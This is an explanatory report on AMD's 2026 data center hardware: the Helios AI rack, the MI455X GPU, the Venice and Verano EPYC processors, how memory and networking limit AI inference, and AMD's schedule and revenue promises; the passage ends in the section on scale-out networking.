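# AMD's second-half 2026 data center roadmap: the Helios rack and the EPYC Venice and Verano processors

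## AI server racks and the companies that sell them

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American chip designer. Its data center business sells two main product lines, EPYC server processors and Instinct accelerators for artificial intelligence (AI). For years AMD sold both as components for other companies to build into servers. In 2026 it set out to sell Helios, a complete AI computer the size of a cabinet, alongside a new EPYC generation codenamed Venice. Another server processor, Verano, is due in 2027. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was already selling cabinet-sized AI computers when AMD first showed its own.

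AI chip companies moved from selling individual chips to selling whole racks because of how large AI models run, especially how they use memory.

### What the GPU and the CPU each do

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the process of finding these numbers, and inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Most of the work is multiplication and addition repeated across billions of numbers. That suits a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that runs tens of thousands of small threads at once. A server CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary server, has far fewer cores, but each is fast and can run any kind of program.

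*Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CPU handles a request before the GPUs do. The CPU receives and schedules the request, splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words, each with an ID number), and launches the work on the GPUs. The answer is then generated one token at a time, and each token requires the CPU at least once, for instance to check whether the answer has ended and to start the next round. A CPU in this role is called a host node or head node.

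A shortage of CPU cores can therefore leave expensive GPUs idle. Chung and colleagues tested servers with four or eight GPUs, giving the software either plenty of CPU cores or barely enough to function. With plenty, the first token of an answer arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times sooner, while some of the set-ups with few cores timed out. The low-core case was extreme, with fewer cores than the software had processes to run. The effect grows with AI agents, programs in which a model works through many steps and calls other tools. At each step, the CPU converts the whole conversation into tokens again, while the GPUs reuse stored results for over 95% of it.

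Engineers are also trying to remove the CPU from the process of serving AI models. *Blink* (2026) describes a design that moves the host CPU's work onto the GPU and a programmable network card. But in every mainstream serving system, the CPU still directs each step.

### Why memory limits speed

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference into two phases. The first, prefill, processes all the tokens of the request together, and arithmetic speed usually limits it. The second, decode, produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires reading the weights from memory again but little arithmetic on each one, so memory bandwidth limits decode.

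That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the GPU in the same package. Its capacity determines how much of a model fits next to one GPU, and its bandwidth determines how fast the GPU can read it. A stack of HBM4, which arrived in 2026, holds up to 64 gigabytes and delivers about 2,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 48 gigabytes and about 1,250 gigabytes per second for the preceding generation, HBM3E. Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that "the memory system is the computer" for these models.

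FP4 is a compact number format that makes models cheaper to run by storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte. A model with one trillion parameters still takes up 500 gigabytes in this format. One GPU in Nvidia's GB300 generation has 279 gigabytes of HBM, so the parameters alone need two GPUs. The GPU in Helios has roughly 430 gigabytes, which is still too little to hold all the parameters.

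Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, is consistent with the estimate. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card describes it as a native four-bit model, and Willison noted in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that the download is 594 gigabytes. The GPUs also need memory for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results and grows with the length of the conversation.

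Memory bandwidth is a separate constraint. A GB300 GPU reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second. If it could hold all 500 gigabytes of weights, reading them for each token would take 62.5 milliseconds, which limits output to 16 tokens a second. Splitting the weights evenly across 72 GPUs that read at the same time would cut the reading time to less than a millisecond.

Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The GPU then doesn't have to read all the weights for every token. Kimi K2 Thinking uses 32 billion of its parameters per token, about 16 gigabytes at four bits, which one such GPU could read in two milliseconds. The design helps less on a busy system, because tokens from different users go to different experts and together use most of the weights. Every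 expert also takes up memory, whether or not a given token uses it.

Models have since outgrown the example. Moonshot AI's 2026 model *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. One conventional server can hold it, since eight GB300-class GPUs have 2.2 terabytes of memory between them. But according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked accelerators for serving it to the public, because of the traffic between the model's experts. Memory capacity explains why large models need several GPUs, but the case for putting dozens in one machine depends on the links between them.

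### Scale-up and scale-out networks

When a model's layers are split across GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange partial results. Each layer that contains experts in a mixture-of-experts model needs two exchanges, one to send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and one to return the results. The speed of these exchanges depends heavily on the path. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures for one GB300 GPU, with links measured in one direction only. The last column is calculated by division.

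| Where the data is | Speed | Time to move 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own HBM | 8,000 GB/s | 0.125 ms |
| Another GPU in the rack, over NVLink | 900 GB/s | 1.1 ms |
| A GPU elsewhere, over InfiniBand or Ethernet | 100 GB/s | 10 ms |

NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, forms a scale-up network. Its links are so fast that software can treat the connected GPUs as one large GPU, and each GPU can read the others' memory directly. InfiniBand and Ethernet form the scale-out network, which sends data in packets and joins many servers or racks into a cluster. A large installation needs both, because training a leading model can take thousands of GPUs, far more than any scale-up network connects.

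Until recently, the scale-up network connected only the four or eight GPUs in a single server. A rack-scale system extends these fast links across a whole rack, the tall cabinet in which data centers mount servers. *UltraEP* (Wei, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical size at 64 GPUs or more. That is often enough to fit all the experts of a layer in one rack, so they can exchange data without using the slower network. Ma and Patterson point out that decode sends frequent, small messages, for which the network's delay matters more than its bandwidth.

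*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports a fairly clean test of how much a wider network helps, using a single Nvidia rack. The paper compares spreading one model's experts over 8 GPUs with spreading them over 64, which reduces the number of experts on each GPU from 48 to six. With 128 tokens per GPU in progress, the wider spread cut the time for one layer by 43%, from 182 to 103 microseconds. It did not reduce each GPU's work with a single token per GPU or with very large batches, so the benefit depends on how busy the machine is.

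A rack's training speed also depends on software. Sul and colleagues tested existing programs for training mixture-of-experts models on Nvidia's racks, and a naive baseline beat all of them in nearly half of the configurations. Their own program, written for the rack, raised training speed by 41% in a production run on 512 GPUs.

### From single chips to whole racks

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 established the category. According to Nvidia, each of its 18 compute trays carries two Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs, for a total of 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. Nine more trays hold the NVLink switches that connect every GPU to every other, and Nvidia says the rack "acts as a single, massive GPU". More than 5,000 copper cables run between the trays. The rack is liquid-cooled and weighs a ton and a half. Its scale-out connection gives each GPU 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, one-eighteenth of NVLink's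 speed in one direction.

Nvidia projected that the rack would serve a 1.8-trillion-parameter model 30 times faster per GPU than Nvidia's previous generation. The comparison was between new chips using the FP4 format and older chips in eight-GPU servers, so the wider scale-up network accounts for only part of the projected speedup.

In an ordinary server, the chip company designs the processor and a server maker works out the rest. Splitting the work this way becomes awkward when 72 GPUs have to operate as one, which gave buyers a practical reason to want the whole rack from one supplier. AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, told a Deutsche Bank conference in August 2024 that wiring, cooling or networking could each become the bottleneck of an AI system. AMD had been designing its chips first, and its partners then optimized the system around them. Papermaster wanted the two jobs to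 start together.

Nvidia's racks cost more than $3 million each, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD's stock rises on surging demand for CPUs and GPUs* (2026). At one point, Nvidia and its manufacturing partners were producing about 1,000 racks of the later GB300 model a week.

### AMD's position by mid-2025

AMD was strong in server CPUs. It had supplied less than 1% of them in 2017, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Enterprise CPU and GPU roadmap*, and its share grew at the expense of Intel, the long-dominant supplier. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD took a record 41% of server CPU revenue with 27.3% of the units, according to Mercury Research figures in HotHardware's *AMD Data Center Server Market Share Hits New High*. Intel still sold far more chips, but AMD's were much more expensive on average. A year later, HotHardware's *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip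 Lead* reported that AMD's share of all x86 processors, the type both companies make, was at a record high.

In GPUs, AMD grew quickly but remained a distant second to Nvidia. It launched its MI300X accelerator in December 2023, and Ross Seymore, the Deutsche Bank analyst who interviewed Papermaster, put the resulting sales at around $5 billion over about a year, up from almost nothing. AMD's entire data center business, including CPUs, brought in $12.6 billion in 2024 and $16.6 billion in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K/A* (2025). In the second quarter of 2025, AMD also booked charges of about $800 million on GPUs made for China after the US government restricted their export. It reversed about $360 million of that later in the year, once it had licenses to ship some of them.

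AMD entered the market through inference, where it could offer more memory per GPU. Papermaster conceded that training was harder because it required more work on networking and on the software that coordinates GPUs across a cluster. Most AI software also runs on Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's general programming tools, which had a head start of roughly two decades over ROCm, AMD's equivalent.

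AMD took a deliberately conservative approach to hardware. Papermaster promised that the MI325 and MI350 accelerators would fit the same base board as the MI300X, so that customers could adopt each new chip without new system infrastructure. But this approach also kept AMD's GPUs in conventional servers, eight to a machine, while Nvidia was connecting 72. In *AMD's Helios rack is finally shipping*, the industry analyst O'Donnell judged in 2026 that Nvidia had taught buyers to expect complete racks, and that AMD "was at a real disadvantage" without one.

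### The purchase of ZT Systems

In August 2024, AMD agreed to buy ZT Systems, a New Jersey company that designed and built servers for the largest cloud providers, for $4.9 billion, including up to $400 million that depended on later milestones. ZT had a manufacturing arm of about 1,500 people and more than 1,000 design engineers, who had much of the expertise AMD lacked. AMD planned from the outset to keep the engineers and sell the factories, because owning factories would have put it in competition with the server makers that buy its chips. In an interview carried by TechCentral, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, explained the deal commercially by saying that with ZT, "we sell more GPUs".

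AMD completed its purchase of ZT on March 31, 2025, for $3.2 billion in cash and 8.3 million AMD shares. AMD announced that day that ZT's former president, Doug Huang, would lead the design teams within its data center unit, and that ZT's founder, Frank Zhang, would help sell the manufacturing business. In May, AMD agreed to sell the factories to Sanmina, an American contract manufacturer, for up to $3 billion in cash and shares.

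That sale closed in October 2025. AMD received $2.4 billion in cash, subject to adjustment, and 1.2 million Sanmina shares, with up to $450 million more if Sanmina's purchase met certain conditions. AMD had paid about $800 million more in cash than it got back, and had also issued shares. It kept selected intellectual property, the rack designers and the "customer enablement" teams that help cloud companies put new systems into service. AMD also made Sanmina a preferred partner for the first production of its new racks. The design staff had been at AMD for about seven months by then. AMD's annual filing for 2025 still described Helios as a platform it had "previewed".

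## June 2025 to May 2026: what AMD promised, and for when

AMD set out its plans for 2026 and 2027 at two of its own events and on its quarterly investor calls. It sometimes gave a quarter for Helios and sometimes only a half-year. It gave 2027 for Verano at both events, but its wording in May 2026 made it easy to assume an earlier launch.

### The June 2025 preview

AMD first showed Helios on June 12, 2025, at its Advancing AI event. In that day's release, AMD (2025) listed the rack's main parts as GPUs from the upcoming Instinct MI400 series, Venice CPUs with the new Zen 6 core design, and network cards codenamed Vulcano. AMD projected that the GPUs would run mixture-of-experts models up to ten times faster than the previous generation. According to a footnote, that figure came from engineering estimates for a future chip. The release doesn't give a launch date for Helios.

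Shilov reported in *AMD unwraps 2027 AI plans* that AMD presented Helios, Venice and Vulcano as its plan for 2026. Lisa Su also said in the presentation that AMD was "already deep in the development of our 2027 rack-scale solution", which would use Verano CPUs and MI500-series GPUs. This was the first time AMD had confirmed the Verano name.

AMD also committed to releasing a new rack every year, so if Helios slipped by six months, the next rack would be due only about six months after it.

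### The November 2025 analyst day

On its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, AMD repeated that Helios and Venice would launch in 2026. Su added that several partners already had their first Venice machines running (Wccftech, 2025).

AMD became more specific on November 11, at a meeting for financial analysts in New York. In a blog post about the meeting, AMD (2025) scheduled Helios for the third quarter of 2026 and the next rack, which would have Verano CPUs and MI500 GPUs, for 2027. The press release from AMD (2025) had the same dates for Helios and the MI500. Neither document has a date for Venice, but Helios needs Venice processors, so AMD would have to have them ready by the third quarter to ship the rack then.

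The GPU in Helios, the MI455X, belongs to the MI400 family, and AMD also refers to it as part of the "MI450 series". AMD executives mostly used "MI450" when they talked to investors.

AMD also set growth targets for the next three to five years. It aimed to increase revenue by more than 35% a year for the whole company, more than 60% for the data center business, and more than 80% for data center AI (its GPUs and the systems around them). It also aimed for more than half of all server CPU revenue and annual earnings above $20 a share. The growth rates are compound averages, so a very strong year can make up for a weak one. Growth of 80% a year multiplies revenue 5.8 times in three years and almost 19 times in five. Whether AMD has met that target won't be known until late 2028 at the earliest.

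### Doubts about the schedule in early 2026

Su showed the Venice and MI455X chips in public, and Mujtaba reported in *AMD CEO Shows Off Worlds First 2nm Chips* that customers would receive them in the second half of 2026. On the February 3 earnings call, Su said that MI450 revenue would begin in the third quarter and reach "significant volume" in the fourth, according to MarketBeat. Futurum Group's *AMD Q4 FY 2025*, an analysis of the results announced that day, mentions AMD's main financial goal for 2027, which was tens of billions of dollars in AI revenue.

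That same month, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that manufacturing delays would push mass production of the 72-GPU system to the second quarter of 2027, according to a later Tom's Hardware article. The firm also expected the system to produce its first "production tokens", meaning its first output in regular service, only in that quarter. Anush Elangovan, who runs AMD's AI software group, publicly rejected the report and said Helios was still on target for the second half of 2026.

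AMD could have met its date for first shipments even if SemiAnalysis was right about mass production, because a company can ship its first racks months before it makes them in large numbers. Buyers then need time to install and test the racks. AMD and SemiAnalysis did disagree about the fourth quarter of 2026, because AMD had promised significant volume by then.

AMD planned to connect the GPUs in Helios through UALink, a new open standard for scale-up networks, but Tom's Hardware wrote in its March roadmap article that it was unclear whether UALink switches would be widely available during 2026. The article suggested that Meta and OpenAI might get all of the first racks, with other customers waiting until 2027.

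In a filing that month, AMD told shareholders that it was on track to begin production shipments of Helios in the second half of 2026, including the first equipment for a large order from Meta. "Second half" allows shipments to start up to three months later than the "third quarter" in the November documents. AMD hadn't withdrawn the earlier date, but it didn't commit to it in the filing either.

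### The earnings call of May 5, 2026

AMD (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion. Its data center business brought in $5.8 billion of that, 57% more than a year earlier. Server CPU revenue grew by more than half. GPU revenue was also well up on the year but slightly down on the previous quarter, which AMD attributed to lower sales in China. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, asked whether GPU sales had grown excluding China. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, replied only that first-quarter sales to China were "not material". AMD forecast double-digit growth in GPU revenue for the second quarter, but the much larger increase it had promised depended on Helios.

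#### Helios and its customers

In the transcript from AMD (2026), Su said in the prepared remarks that AMD had begun sampling MI450-series GPUs, or sending early chips to its lead customers to test. She said production shipments of Helios were on track to ramp in the second half of the year. Thomas O'Malley of Barclays later asked whether AMD still expected most of the year's growth in the fourth quarter. Su answered that AMD would start with "initial volume in Q3, with a significant ramp in Q4", and continue to ramp in the first quarter of 2027.

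The timetable hadn't changed since February, but AMD was now repeating it with three fewer months to go and after SemiAnalysis's report. Su didn't say how many racks "initial volume" meant, so a fairly small shipment would keep the promise.

Su also said that lead customers' forecasts for the MI450 series had risen above AMD's initial plans, and that new customers were discussing large deployments, "including additional multi-gigawatt opportunities". Buyers of AI hardware often measure an order by the electric power it will draw, and AMD already had signed contracts with OpenAI and Meta for up to six gigawatts each. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked whether the extra demand came from these two or from others. Su said that all customers' combined forecasts for 2027 were above plan and that a wider range of companies now wanted the GPUs at significant scale, mostly for inference. She named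 no new buyer, and the additional "opportunities" were only possible sales.

To support the forecasts, Su said that AMD knew which data centers would house the GPUs it expected to deploy in 2027. Chips, memory and data center space were in short supply. She said that AMD had secured enough memory to exceed its targets and that much more electric power would become available in 2027.

#### The financial promises

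Given these forecasts, Su expressed "strong and increasing confidence" that AMD would earn tens of billions of dollars in data center AI revenue in 2027. Read literally, "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion, more than AMD's whole data center business brought in during 2025. Su also expected AMD to exceed its target of more than 80% annual growth in data center AI "in the coming years".

AMD had already announced the 2027 revenue goal three months earlier. The claim that it would beat its growth target was new, but Su gave no new percentage, and the existing target of "more than 80%" had no upper limit. Both promises will also be hard for outsiders to check, because AMD's quarterly release gives one revenue figure for the whole data center segment and none for GPUs alone. Investors therefore depend on what executives choose to disclose on calls.

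Hu warned that the MI450 would earn a lower gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) than AMD's average. Hu said strong server CPU sales would offset some of that effect once Helios ramped up. On the adjusted basis AMD uses with investors, the company's gross margin was 55% in the first quarter, and Hu expected 56% in the second. C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald asked why AMD didn't use the shortage of computing power to earn more on each GPU. Hu said AMD's priority at this stage was revenue growth, and that margins would improve as volumes rose.

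#### Venice and the demand for CPUs

Su said AMD was "on track to launch Venice later this year" but did not name a quarter. More customers were testing the processor and preparing systems for it than at the same stage of any earlier EPYC generation.

AMD had also raised its forecast for the server CPU market that Venice would enter. In November it had expected global spending on server CPUs to grow by about 18% a year, to roughly $60 billion in 2030. It now expected growth of more than 35% a year, to over $120 billion. Both forecasts imply a market of about $26 billion in 2025. Su attributed most of the increase to AI agents. Data centers used to install one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, mainly as a host node, and Su saw that ratio moving closer to one to one.

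AMD forecast that its second-quarter server CPU revenue would be more than 70% higher than a year earlier. Su repeated the aim of winning more than half of the market's revenue. AMD's share reached a record 46% in the first quarter, according to Mercury Research figures in Tom's Hardware's *AMD begins production ramp of 256-core EPYC Venice* (2026). The CPU promises extended a business that was already growing fast, but AMD had never shipped a product like Helios in volume.

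AMD's shares still rose, closing at a record $467.51 on May 22, more than double their price at the start of the year. The Miami Herald's *AMD just beat rival chipmakers to the punch* (2026), a story from the financial site TheStreet, called the Helios ramp one of the main risks to AMD, and possibly the main one.

In early June, Matthew Ramsay, AMD's head of investor relations, said that several customers had "full Helios racks in their own data center" running their full production workload, according to Stocktwits' *AMD CFO Says Agentic AI Is Driving 'Tremendous' CPU Demand*. AMD was still saying then that the MI450 was sampling and that Helios would launch in the second half of the year. The racks must have been early units, so Ramsay's remark is evidence that the design worked, but not that AMD could make the rack in quantity.

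### How Verano came to have a 2026 date

AMD did not say on its May call that it would launch both Venice and Verano in the second half of 2026. Some accounts of the call report that it did, and three of AMD's statements that day could give that impression.

Su said that the Venice family "spans a broad set of CPUs", including Verano, which AMD had designed specifically for AI infrastructure. Shortly afterwards, AMD promised to launch Venice "later this year". A listener who took "Venice" to mean the whole family would conclude that Verano was also coming in 2026. Su later told Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo that AMD had added Verano "in the Venice time frame". In its results release, AMD named Meta as a lead customer for the "upcoming 6th Gen AMD EPYC CPUs, codenamed 'Venice' and 'Verano'". AMD did not give a year for Verano in any of the three statements that mention it.

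Press reports that explicitly give Verano a 2026 launch date are hard to find. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Doubles Server CPU Forecast to $120 Billion*, quoted Su's sentence about the Venice family but told readers to expect Verano in 2027. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that AMD would ship Helios "later this year". Tom's Hardware described Verano as "another 6th Gen EPYC processor" in its report on Venice's production. The 2026 date most likely arose when people condensed these statements and assumed that processors in the same family would launch together.

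Reporters had been confused about the two chips since the first event. In June 2025, SemiAccurate's *AMD Lays Out their MI350, MI400, and MI500 Roadmap* (2025) presented Verano as the next generation after Venice. Its writer, Charlie Demerjian, corrected this four days later, explaining that Verano was a variant of Venice and that the real successor was codenamed Florence. ITPro also called Verano the successor in *AMD chief exec Lisa Su says its new Helios AI rack is*, and TweakTown's *AMD confirms next-next-gen Zen 7-based EPYC 'Verano' CPUs* wrongly said it used Zen 7 cores. But ITPro and TweakTown both had the right year, 2027.

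AMD cleared up much of this on May 21, when it announced that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had begun ramping production of Venice. In that release, AMD (2026) described Verano as a sixth-generation EPYC, the same generation as Venice, and as "a follow on" to it. AMD still gave no year for Verano. On the August earnings call, Su again placed Verano in the 2027 rack with the MI500 GPUs, as GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* (2026) reported.

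### AMD's promises as of May 2026

Where AMD used a loose phrase, the last column takes the reading that would be easiest for AMD to meet.

| Promise | AMD's date | What would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| First Helios shipments | Third quarter of 2026 | Production racks leave for a customer by the end of September |
| Significant Helios ramp | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Helios revenue is clearly higher than in the third quarter |
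| First shipments for Meta's order | Second half of 2026 | Helios racks with Meta's custom GPU ship by the end of December |
| Venice launch | "Later this year" | AMD launches the processor by the end of December 2026 |
| Next rack, with Verano and MI500 | 2027 | AMD launches the rack by the end of December 2027 |
| "Tens of billions" in data center AI revenue | 2027 | At least $20 billion in the year, without server CPUs sold separately |
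| Data center AI growth above 80% a year | Three to five years from November 2025 | Revenue rises more than 5.8-fold in three years, or almost 19-fold in five |
| Over half of server CPU revenue | Three to five years from November 2025 | AMD's share passes 50% |

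## July 2026: how the Helios rack works

AMD launched Helios on July 23, 2026, at its Advancing AI event in San Francisco. AMD (2026) announced that the rack was in production, with 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 Venice CPUs in each. AMD designs the rack and supplies its main chips, while companies such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro build and sell it. AMD's product page, *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, describes Helios as "a reference design, not a product for sale". Large cloud companies can adapt the design to their own buildings, so the racks they install may differ from AMD's published specifications.

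### The cabinet and its trays

The cabinet is 1.2 meters wide, about double the width of an ordinary server rack, and 1.3 meters deep. It follows Open Rack Wide, a format that Meta introduced in October 2025 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data center hardware designs. The same day, AMD (2025) presented Helios as a rack built on the new format and said the double width suited the power, cooling and maintenance needs of large AI systems.

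Most of the rack consists of 24 trays, each 48 millimeters high. Eighteen are compute trays, each with four GPUs and one CPU. The other six are switch trays, which connect the GPUs to one another. The switch trays sit in the middle of the rack, with nine compute trays above and nine below, which keeps the copper cables short. Power equipment and a management switch take up much of the remaining space.

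### The MI455X GPU

The MI455X consists of 12 chiplets (small dies that work together as one chip) and 12 stacks of HBM4 memory in a single package. Eight of the chiplets do the arithmetic. TSMC makes these compute chiplets on its 2-nanometer process and the two base dies beneath them on a 3-nanometer process. Each base die connects four compute chiplets to six of the memory stacks and contains 96 megabytes of cache, a small, fast memory for frequently used data (xpu.pub, 2026). The last two chiplets handle the links to other chips.

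With this construction, AMD can use TSMC's newest process only for the arithmetic. It can also use chiplets with small defects. According to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, each compute chiplet has 34 processing units, and AMD enables only 32.

AMD's white paper lists a peak FP4 speed of 40.26 petaflops for the GPU, or about 40 million billion operations a second. The GPU has 256 active units and a top clock speed of 2.4 gigahertz, so the peak figure equals 65,536 operations per unit per clock cycle. The previous GPU, the MI355X, also had 256 active units but reached only about 10 petaflops. AMD got the fourfold increase by making each unit do more work per cycle.

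#### Memory: 432 gigabytes

Each MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, according to AMD's white paper, specification page and launch slides. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) gives 423 gigabytes, but that is almost certainly a typo. The 432 figure also matches the total for 12 stacks of 36 gigabytes each, which ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, says were the largest HBM4 stacks then available.

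The MI355X had 288 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks. Its memory bandwidth was 8 terabytes per second, and the MI455X reaches 23.3. Most of that increase comes from adding data connections between the GPU and its memory. An HBM4 stack has 2,048, twice as many as an HBM3E stack, and AMD also used 50% more stacks, so the total tripled to 24,576. ServeTheHome points out that making nearly 25,000 connections without a fault is difficult, and that it had to be done with CoWoS-L, a TSMC packaging method AMD had never used before.

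The final specification for Helios is 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth per GPU, but some descriptions give a lower figure of 19.6, or about 1,400 for the rack. AMD printed the lower figure in a brochure before the launch, and it was still in the Q&A section of the product page afterwards.

AMD also designed the MI455X GPU so that a single memory read can supply several processing units at once. Many of these units need the same model weights at the same time, and StorageReview says sharing reads can raise the effective reading speed by up to four times.

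### From one GPU to the whole rack

AMD's main figures for the rack are 72 times its figures for one GPU. FP8 is an eight-bit number format that is more precise than FP4 but runs at half the speed on this chip. The network speeds include traffic in both directions.

| Measure | One MI455X | Multiplied by 72 | AMD's rounded rack figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 speed | 40.26 petaflops | 2,899 petaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
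| Peak FP8 speed | 20.13 petaflops | 1,449 petaflops | 1.4 exaflops |
| HBM4 capacity | 432 GB | 31,104 GB | 31 TB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1,678 TB/s | 1.7 PB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 259 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 0.6 TB/s | 43.2 TB/s | 43 TB/s |

The four GPUs in a single compute tray could hold the 1.4 terabytes of weights in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with about 330 gigabytes to spare. Spreading the model over the whole rack would leave almost 30 terabytes for the key-value caches of many users' conversations. All 72 GPUs working in parallel could read the full set of weights in less than a millisecond.

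These totals are theoretical peaks, and AMD measured less in its own tests. In the launch slides, AMD reported 20 petaflops of FP4 arithmetic on an MI455X, about half the peak. AMD told StorageReview that it ran this test on the calculation size that suits the chip best, so most real programs will get less. In a test of the attention step of decode, AMD measured memory bandwidth of 20 terabytes per second, 86% of the peak. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so the low arithmetic result matters more for training and prefill.

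### From the CPU to the GPUs

A user's request enters a compute tray through a network card codenamed Salina, which connects the tray to the ordinary data center network at 400 gigabits per second. The CPU prepares the request and passes it to the GPUs.

Accounts of the launch disagree about which CPU the rack uses. Mujtaba (2026) reported in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* that it has 256-core processors. AMD's launch slides list 4,600 CPU cores for the rack, about the total for 18 such processors. But the white paper, which describes the tray part by part, lists the 96-core EPYC 9G76, and 18 of those give the reference rack 1,728 cores.

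The Helios reference design uses the 96-core Venice processor, but customers can choose one with more cores. AMD wrote in an engineering blog post that the rack's CPUs have "up to 256 cores", and it confirmed to StorageReview that any Venice processor fits the socket. AMD chose the 96-core model because its cores run at up to 5 gigahertz, and a host node needs fast cores more than many cores. This model provides 24 CPU cores per GPU. Chung and colleagues found that GPUs stall when the CPU has barely enough cores, so a customer whose software does a lot of work on the CPU might choose a processor with more cores.

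The CPU connects to each of its four GPUs through Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link between chips. Each link has 16 lanes that each carry 64 gigabits per second, for a total of 128 gigabytes per second in each direction. The links are also cache-coherent, meaning the hardware keeps the CPU's and GPU's copies of shared data consistent. The CPU can therefore work directly on data in the GPU's memory without software having to manage separate copies.

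The link to the CPU is the slowest of the GPU's main connections. Filling one GPU's 432 gigabytes from CPU memory takes at least 3.4 seconds. Filling all four GPUs in a tray from the data center network takes about 35 seconds, because the data comes through the tray's single Salina card. These delays matter little when a model stays loaded for days, but they slow a service that often switches between models.

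The tray's solid-state drives are also attached to the CPU, so data from local storage must cross the same link to reach a GPU. StorageReview counts this as a weakness of the design. AMD partly addresses it with the Salina card, which can move key-value caches that outgrow the GPU's memory to CPU memory or a drive. The card can bring them back later, so the GPU doesn't have to compute them again. The reference tray has one terabyte of CPU memory, and customers can install more.

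### From GPU to GPU: UALink over Ethernet

Each MI455X has 36 links to the scale-up network, and each link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction. Together they provide 1.8 terabytes per second each way, or 3.6 counting both directions, as AMD prefers to do. The MI355X had 1.07 terabytes per second counted the same way.

In the older eight-GPU servers, each GPU had a direct link to each of the other seven. Direct wiring doesn't work for 72 GPUs, because each would need 71 links and could use only a small fraction of its bandwidth to reach any one neighbor. Helios instead sends all traffic between GPUs through 12 switch chips, two in each switch tray. Each GPU has 36 links, three to each switch chip, so data passes through exactly one switch chip between any two GPUs.

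AMD gives three reasons for using switches. A GPU can use its full bandwidth to communicate with a single other GPU when a program needs it. All the routes are equally fast, so software doesn't have to keep related work on neighboring GPUs. Every connection has the same protection against faults. The GPU's hardware automatically divides each transfer among the links, so programs don't have to account for the wiring.

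#### Why AMD used Ethernet

UALink normally needs purpose-built switches. When AMD presented its MI400 chips at the CES trade show in January, Tom's Hardware named Astera Labs, Auradine, Enfabrica and Xconn as the suppliers that UALink depended on. If these companies didn't deliver switch chips in the second half of 2026, AMD would need another way to connect the rack.

AMD chose to connect the rack's GPUs with UALink over Ethernet, or UALoE. The GPU packs UALink's memory requests into Ethernet frames, the standard packets of data center networks, so an ordinary Ethernet switch can forward them. According to StorageReview, the reference rack uses Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, a switch chip that large cloud companies also use in their general networks. The rack has 12 of these chips, and each handles 216 GPU links, which take up 432 of its 512 lanes.

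AMD's white paper presents Ethernet as the better choice because it is mature and many companies support it. The supply of UALink switches probably mattered at least as much. AMD had promised Helios for 2026 and could count on getting Ethernet switches in time, but not UALink switches.

Running UALink over Ethernet sacrifices some efficiency. Every Ethernet frame adds addressing information to the data it carries, and this overhead is proportionally larger for small messages. General-purpose switches also tend to take longer to forward data than switches built only for memory traffic. Tom's Hardware noted that UALink was not really meant to run over Ethernet, and warned in a later article that Ethernet's downsides could hurt performance. It also reported that Helios systems with native UALink would be available.

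AMD reduced the overhead by building a compact Ethernet interface into the GPU. The interface handles only memory traffic over short distances. In AMD's tests, an MI455X reached 3.2 terabytes per second over the scale-up network, 89% of the peak, so Ethernet does not waste much bandwidth on large transfers. But the tests don't measure delay, which matters more for the small messages sent during decode. Measuring the effect of delay will require running real models on full racks.

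UALoE also affects AMD's claim that Helios is open. The standards are public and another company could make a compatible switch, but every switch chip in the reference design comes from Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *HPE adopts AMD's Helios rack architecture for 2026 AI systems* reported that HPE's version of the rack would also use an Ethernet network developed with Broadcom.

### From one rack to another

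Training a leading model takes many racks, so each GPU also has its own connections to the scale-out network. In the full configuration, each GPU has three Vulcano network cards, or 216 per rack, made by AMD's Pensando networking division. Each card can send 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second while receiving at the same rate.

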